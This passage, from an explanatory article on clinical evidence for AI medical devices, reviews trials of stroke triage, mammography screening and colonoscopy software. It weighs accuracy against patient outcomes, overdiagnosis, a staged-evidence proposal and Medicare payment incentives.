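The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so its results leave out people whose clots the software missed and who never got the treatment, as well as the time that staff lost to false alarms. They also can't show how much of the time saved was due to the image analysis rather than the app. A messaging system without AI might have saved some of that time.

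Other studies have mostly found faster treatment too. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software* pooled 12 studies with 15,595 patients and found that the time from arrival to thrombectomy fell by half a standard deviation. In Sweden, *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* reports that the median time from scan to thrombectomy fell from 47 to 35 minutes after a hospital introduced a different program, Brainomix 360 Stroke. But before-and-after studies like the Swedish one can credit software with improvements that were already under way. Some also have ties to the vendor. For example, *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) has a co-author who works for Viz.ai.

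The review *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* concludes that researchers still haven't proved that these tools improve independence, survival or quality of life, in large part because trials would have to be very large. If faster treatment raised the share of independent patients from 32 to 34 percent, a trial would need about 17,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

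### Mammography

The largest trial of this kind, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening program to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, Transpara, software from ScreenPoint Medical, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

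*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The primary endpoint was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next one due. These cancers are a better measure than accuracy on stored images because screening failed to catch them in time. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

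| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if it led to no more than 20 percent more interval cancers. The rate was 0.88 times that of the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed. The trial therefore shows that the AI method wasn't much worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers. The method also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce.

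The rise in sensitivity looks like proof of a benefit, but it could partly reflect overdiagnosis. The researchers counted interval cancers as the ones that screening had missed:

Sensitivity = screen-detected cancers / (screen-detected cancers + interval cancers)

In the trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years (interval cancers). Sensitivity with AI, the share of these cancers found at screening, was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 and all 1.4 extra cancers had been harmless, the formula would still have given 78.4 percent.

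The other extra cancers may be ones that radiologists would have found at the next screening, in which case finding them early could help, or ones that would never have caused trouble. The European panel notes that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit. Gommers and colleagues also found fewer large or invasive interval cancers in the AI group, although they didn't test those differences statistically. Fewer cancers in the AI group at its next screening would support the panel's view. Showing an effect on deaths would take many more years.

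American hospitals should be careful with these results. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, so there is usually no second reading for the software to save. A buyer should also check that the FDA cleared Transpara for everything the trial used it to do, including deciding how many radiologists read each mammogram.

The software version matters too. MASAI used Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 percent. The update mainly improved recognition of cancers that radiologists already find, so it would not necessarily improve on the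 MASAI result.

### Colonoscopy

Medtronic's GI Genius marks possible polyps on the screen as a doctor performs a colonoscopy. The doctor can immediately remove adenomas, the polyps that sometimes turn into cancer. In *COLO‐DETECT*, a British trial of the device, Seager, Sharp and colleagues reason that if doctors miss fewer polyps, fewer patients should develop cancer after a colonoscopy.

*Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pooled seven randomized trials with 9,639 patients. Doctors who used the device were 1.12 times as likely to find at least one adenoma in a patient as doctors who didn't (95 percent confidence interval, 1.03 to 1.22). If doctors without the device found adenomas in 40 of every 100 patients, doctors with it would find them in about 45.

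For advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal and more likely to become cancer, there was no difference (ratio 1.01, interval 0.90 to 1.13). Only three of the trials provided data on them, so a modest benefit is possible. But the result suggests that most of the additional polyps are small and that many of these would never have become dangerous. Removing them carries a slight risk, and the patient may need another colonoscopy sooner. To find out whether the device prevents cancer, researchers would have to follow a very large number of patients for years.

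GI Genius is good evidence that counting trials isn't enough to tell whether patients do better. It has been tested in more randomized trials than most devices ever will be, and those trials leave that question open.

### Which devices need an outcome trial

Defenders of the present system can reply that regulators and doctors rarely demand outcome trials for any diagnostic test. Doctors adopted CT scanners because the pictures were better, without waiting for a trial to show that patients lived longer. Lunde and colleagues concede that evidence gaps aren't unique to AI. They had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they can't show that AI-enabled devices have less outcome evidence than others. They also overstate the contrast with implants when they say nobody can adopt one without proof of clinical impact, since the FDA cleared Lora Lohr's pacemaker lead by comparing it with older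 ones.

If software detects a condition as well as a specialist does and finds the same patients as existing tests, and earlier trials have shown that treating those patients helps, accuracy is most of what a buyer needs to know. Accuracy isn't enough when the software finds different patients, such as people with smaller tumors or no symptoms, because the earlier trials didn't include them. It also isn't enough when the software changes what clinicians do in ways that an accuracy test can't measure.

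| Software | What could go wrong for the patient | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | A lesion disappears from the picture | A study of whether readers still find lesions |
| Triage | Nobody acts on the flag, or false alarms delay other patients | A staggered introduction in random order that measures time to treatment |
| Detection in screening | Extra findings lead to needless treatment | A large randomized trial that follows patients past the next screening |
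| Diagnosis without a specialist | Patients with the disease don't get follow-up care | An accuracy trial, plus a count of how many patients get treated |
| Treatment advice | A wrong recommendation causes direct harm | A randomized trial with patient outcomes |

Retinal software belongs in the fourth row. IDx-DR's trial measured the software's accuracy in primary-care offices but not its effect on patients' vision. Doctors already know that treating diabetic eye disease can save sight, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for people to go blind. They could randomly assign clinics to use the software or not, then count how many patients with the disease saw a specialist and got treatment.

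Software that reads electrocardiograms may need different evidence depending on what it is used for. If it detects an abnormal rhythm that a cardiologist would also recognize, an accuracy study may be enough. If it predicts a weak heart in someone who feels well, it is closer to screening. Researchers would first need to check how many of those predictions an ultrasound confirms. They would then need to check whether people treated after a prediction have fewer hospital admissions or live longer than similar people whose doctors never saw the prediction.

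A buyer can quickly find out what trial evidence a vendor has. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of Lunde's co-authors, told AuntMinnie that practices should ask for the trial's registration number and primary endpoint, whether the trial's patients resemble their own, and who was excluded. A third of the radiology trials and 42 percent of the cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant patients.

### A proposal for staged evidence

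Lunde and colleagues want companies to produce evidence in three phases:

- **Before clearance:** tests on stored data from diverse patients, with a mandatory description of who they were.
- **Around the time of clearance:** a prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary care, with goals for safety and usability set in advance.
- **After clearance:** a trial at several centers with at least 2,000 patients, which measures patient outcomes and reports them for different groups.

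They also want the FDA to require companies to register prospective trials for every class II and III AI-enabled device before clearance.

The order makes sense because patients wouldn't have to wait for the longest trial before getting a useful device, and a company would discover practical problems before paying for that trial. Registration is the strongest part of the plan, because it costs little and makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. If a company runs an unregistered trial and the software doesn't help, the public may never hear of it.

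The fixed numbers are harder to defend. The paper justifies the threshold of 500 on the grounds that most current trials fall below it, which shows only that the threshold is demanding. A trial of 2,000 patients is too small for some questions and unnecessary for others. In the MASAI control group, 2,000 women would have had three or four interval cancers, far too few to compare two methods. A stroke trial with 2,000 patients could reliably detect an increase in independence from 32 to 38 percent, but probably not a smaller one. For software that only removes noise from images, a study in which 10 radiologists look for liver tumors would reveal more than an outcome trial of any size.

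Another difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that a company may replace the software before the trial ends, as ScreenPoint did with Transpara. Comparing the two versions on the same cases, as IMVARIA did for Fibresolve, shows only whether the accuracy has changed. If the new version finds different cancers, the trial's results may no longer apply.

The FDA also couldn't require all this on its own. Under the least burdensome rule, a 510(k) reviewer usually can't ask for a trial that measures survival. Congress would have to change the standard, or someone other than the FDA would have to ask for the evidence.

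### Who pays, and for what

Lunde and colleagues want Medicare and private insurers to link payment to demonstrated benefit, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026). They argue that payers now cover cleared devices whether or not there is outcome evidence, and that investors in start-ups care more about clearance than about patients' results. A company that spends its money on a long trial may therefore lose to one that spends it on sales.

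By mid-2024, Medicare had set payment for very few of the devices on the FDA's list. For a hospital stay, it generally pays a fixed amount that depends mainly on the diagnosis, and the hospital has to pay for any software out of that amount.

Medicare sometimes pays extra for software when the evidence that it helps patients is limited. In 2021 it granted an add-on payment for automated detection of large clots, on top of the fixed amount for the hospital stay. According to Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, Medicare did this in recognition of improved patient outcomes associated with the software. But most of the studies available then were before-and-after comparisons at single hospitals. The Houston trial, reported in 2023, found faster treatment but no clear difference in disability.

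The early payment also made the trial harder to run. The researchers explain that the hospitals were reluctant to go without the software for long because the FDA had cleared it, earlier studies were favorable and Medicare was paying for it. That was one reason the researchers switched it on in steps over about a year, which left them with 243 patients. Few hospitals will agree to go without a product for a trial once a payer has treated its benefit as established.

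Without a separate payment, hospitals have reason to buy software that saves them money, whether or not it helps patients. A hospital notices at once if its radiologists have 44 percent less to read. If screening prevents an advanced cancer five years later, the patient benefits and an insurer saves money, but the saving doesn't appear in the hospital's budget. Where insurers pay for each procedure, software that finds more small polyps can increase a hospital's income without preventing any cancer.

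Payers could use the Houston researchers' method. Medicare, for example, could temporarily pay hospitals that agree to switch on a product in random order and report how their patients do, and stop paying if the results are poor. With several hundred hospitals, such a program could detect differences that a trial at four hospitals couldn't, and the company wouldn't have to finance the whole trial. The program would suit triage and treatment software best, because the results arrive within months. It would also have the comparison group that the TEMPO pilot may lack.
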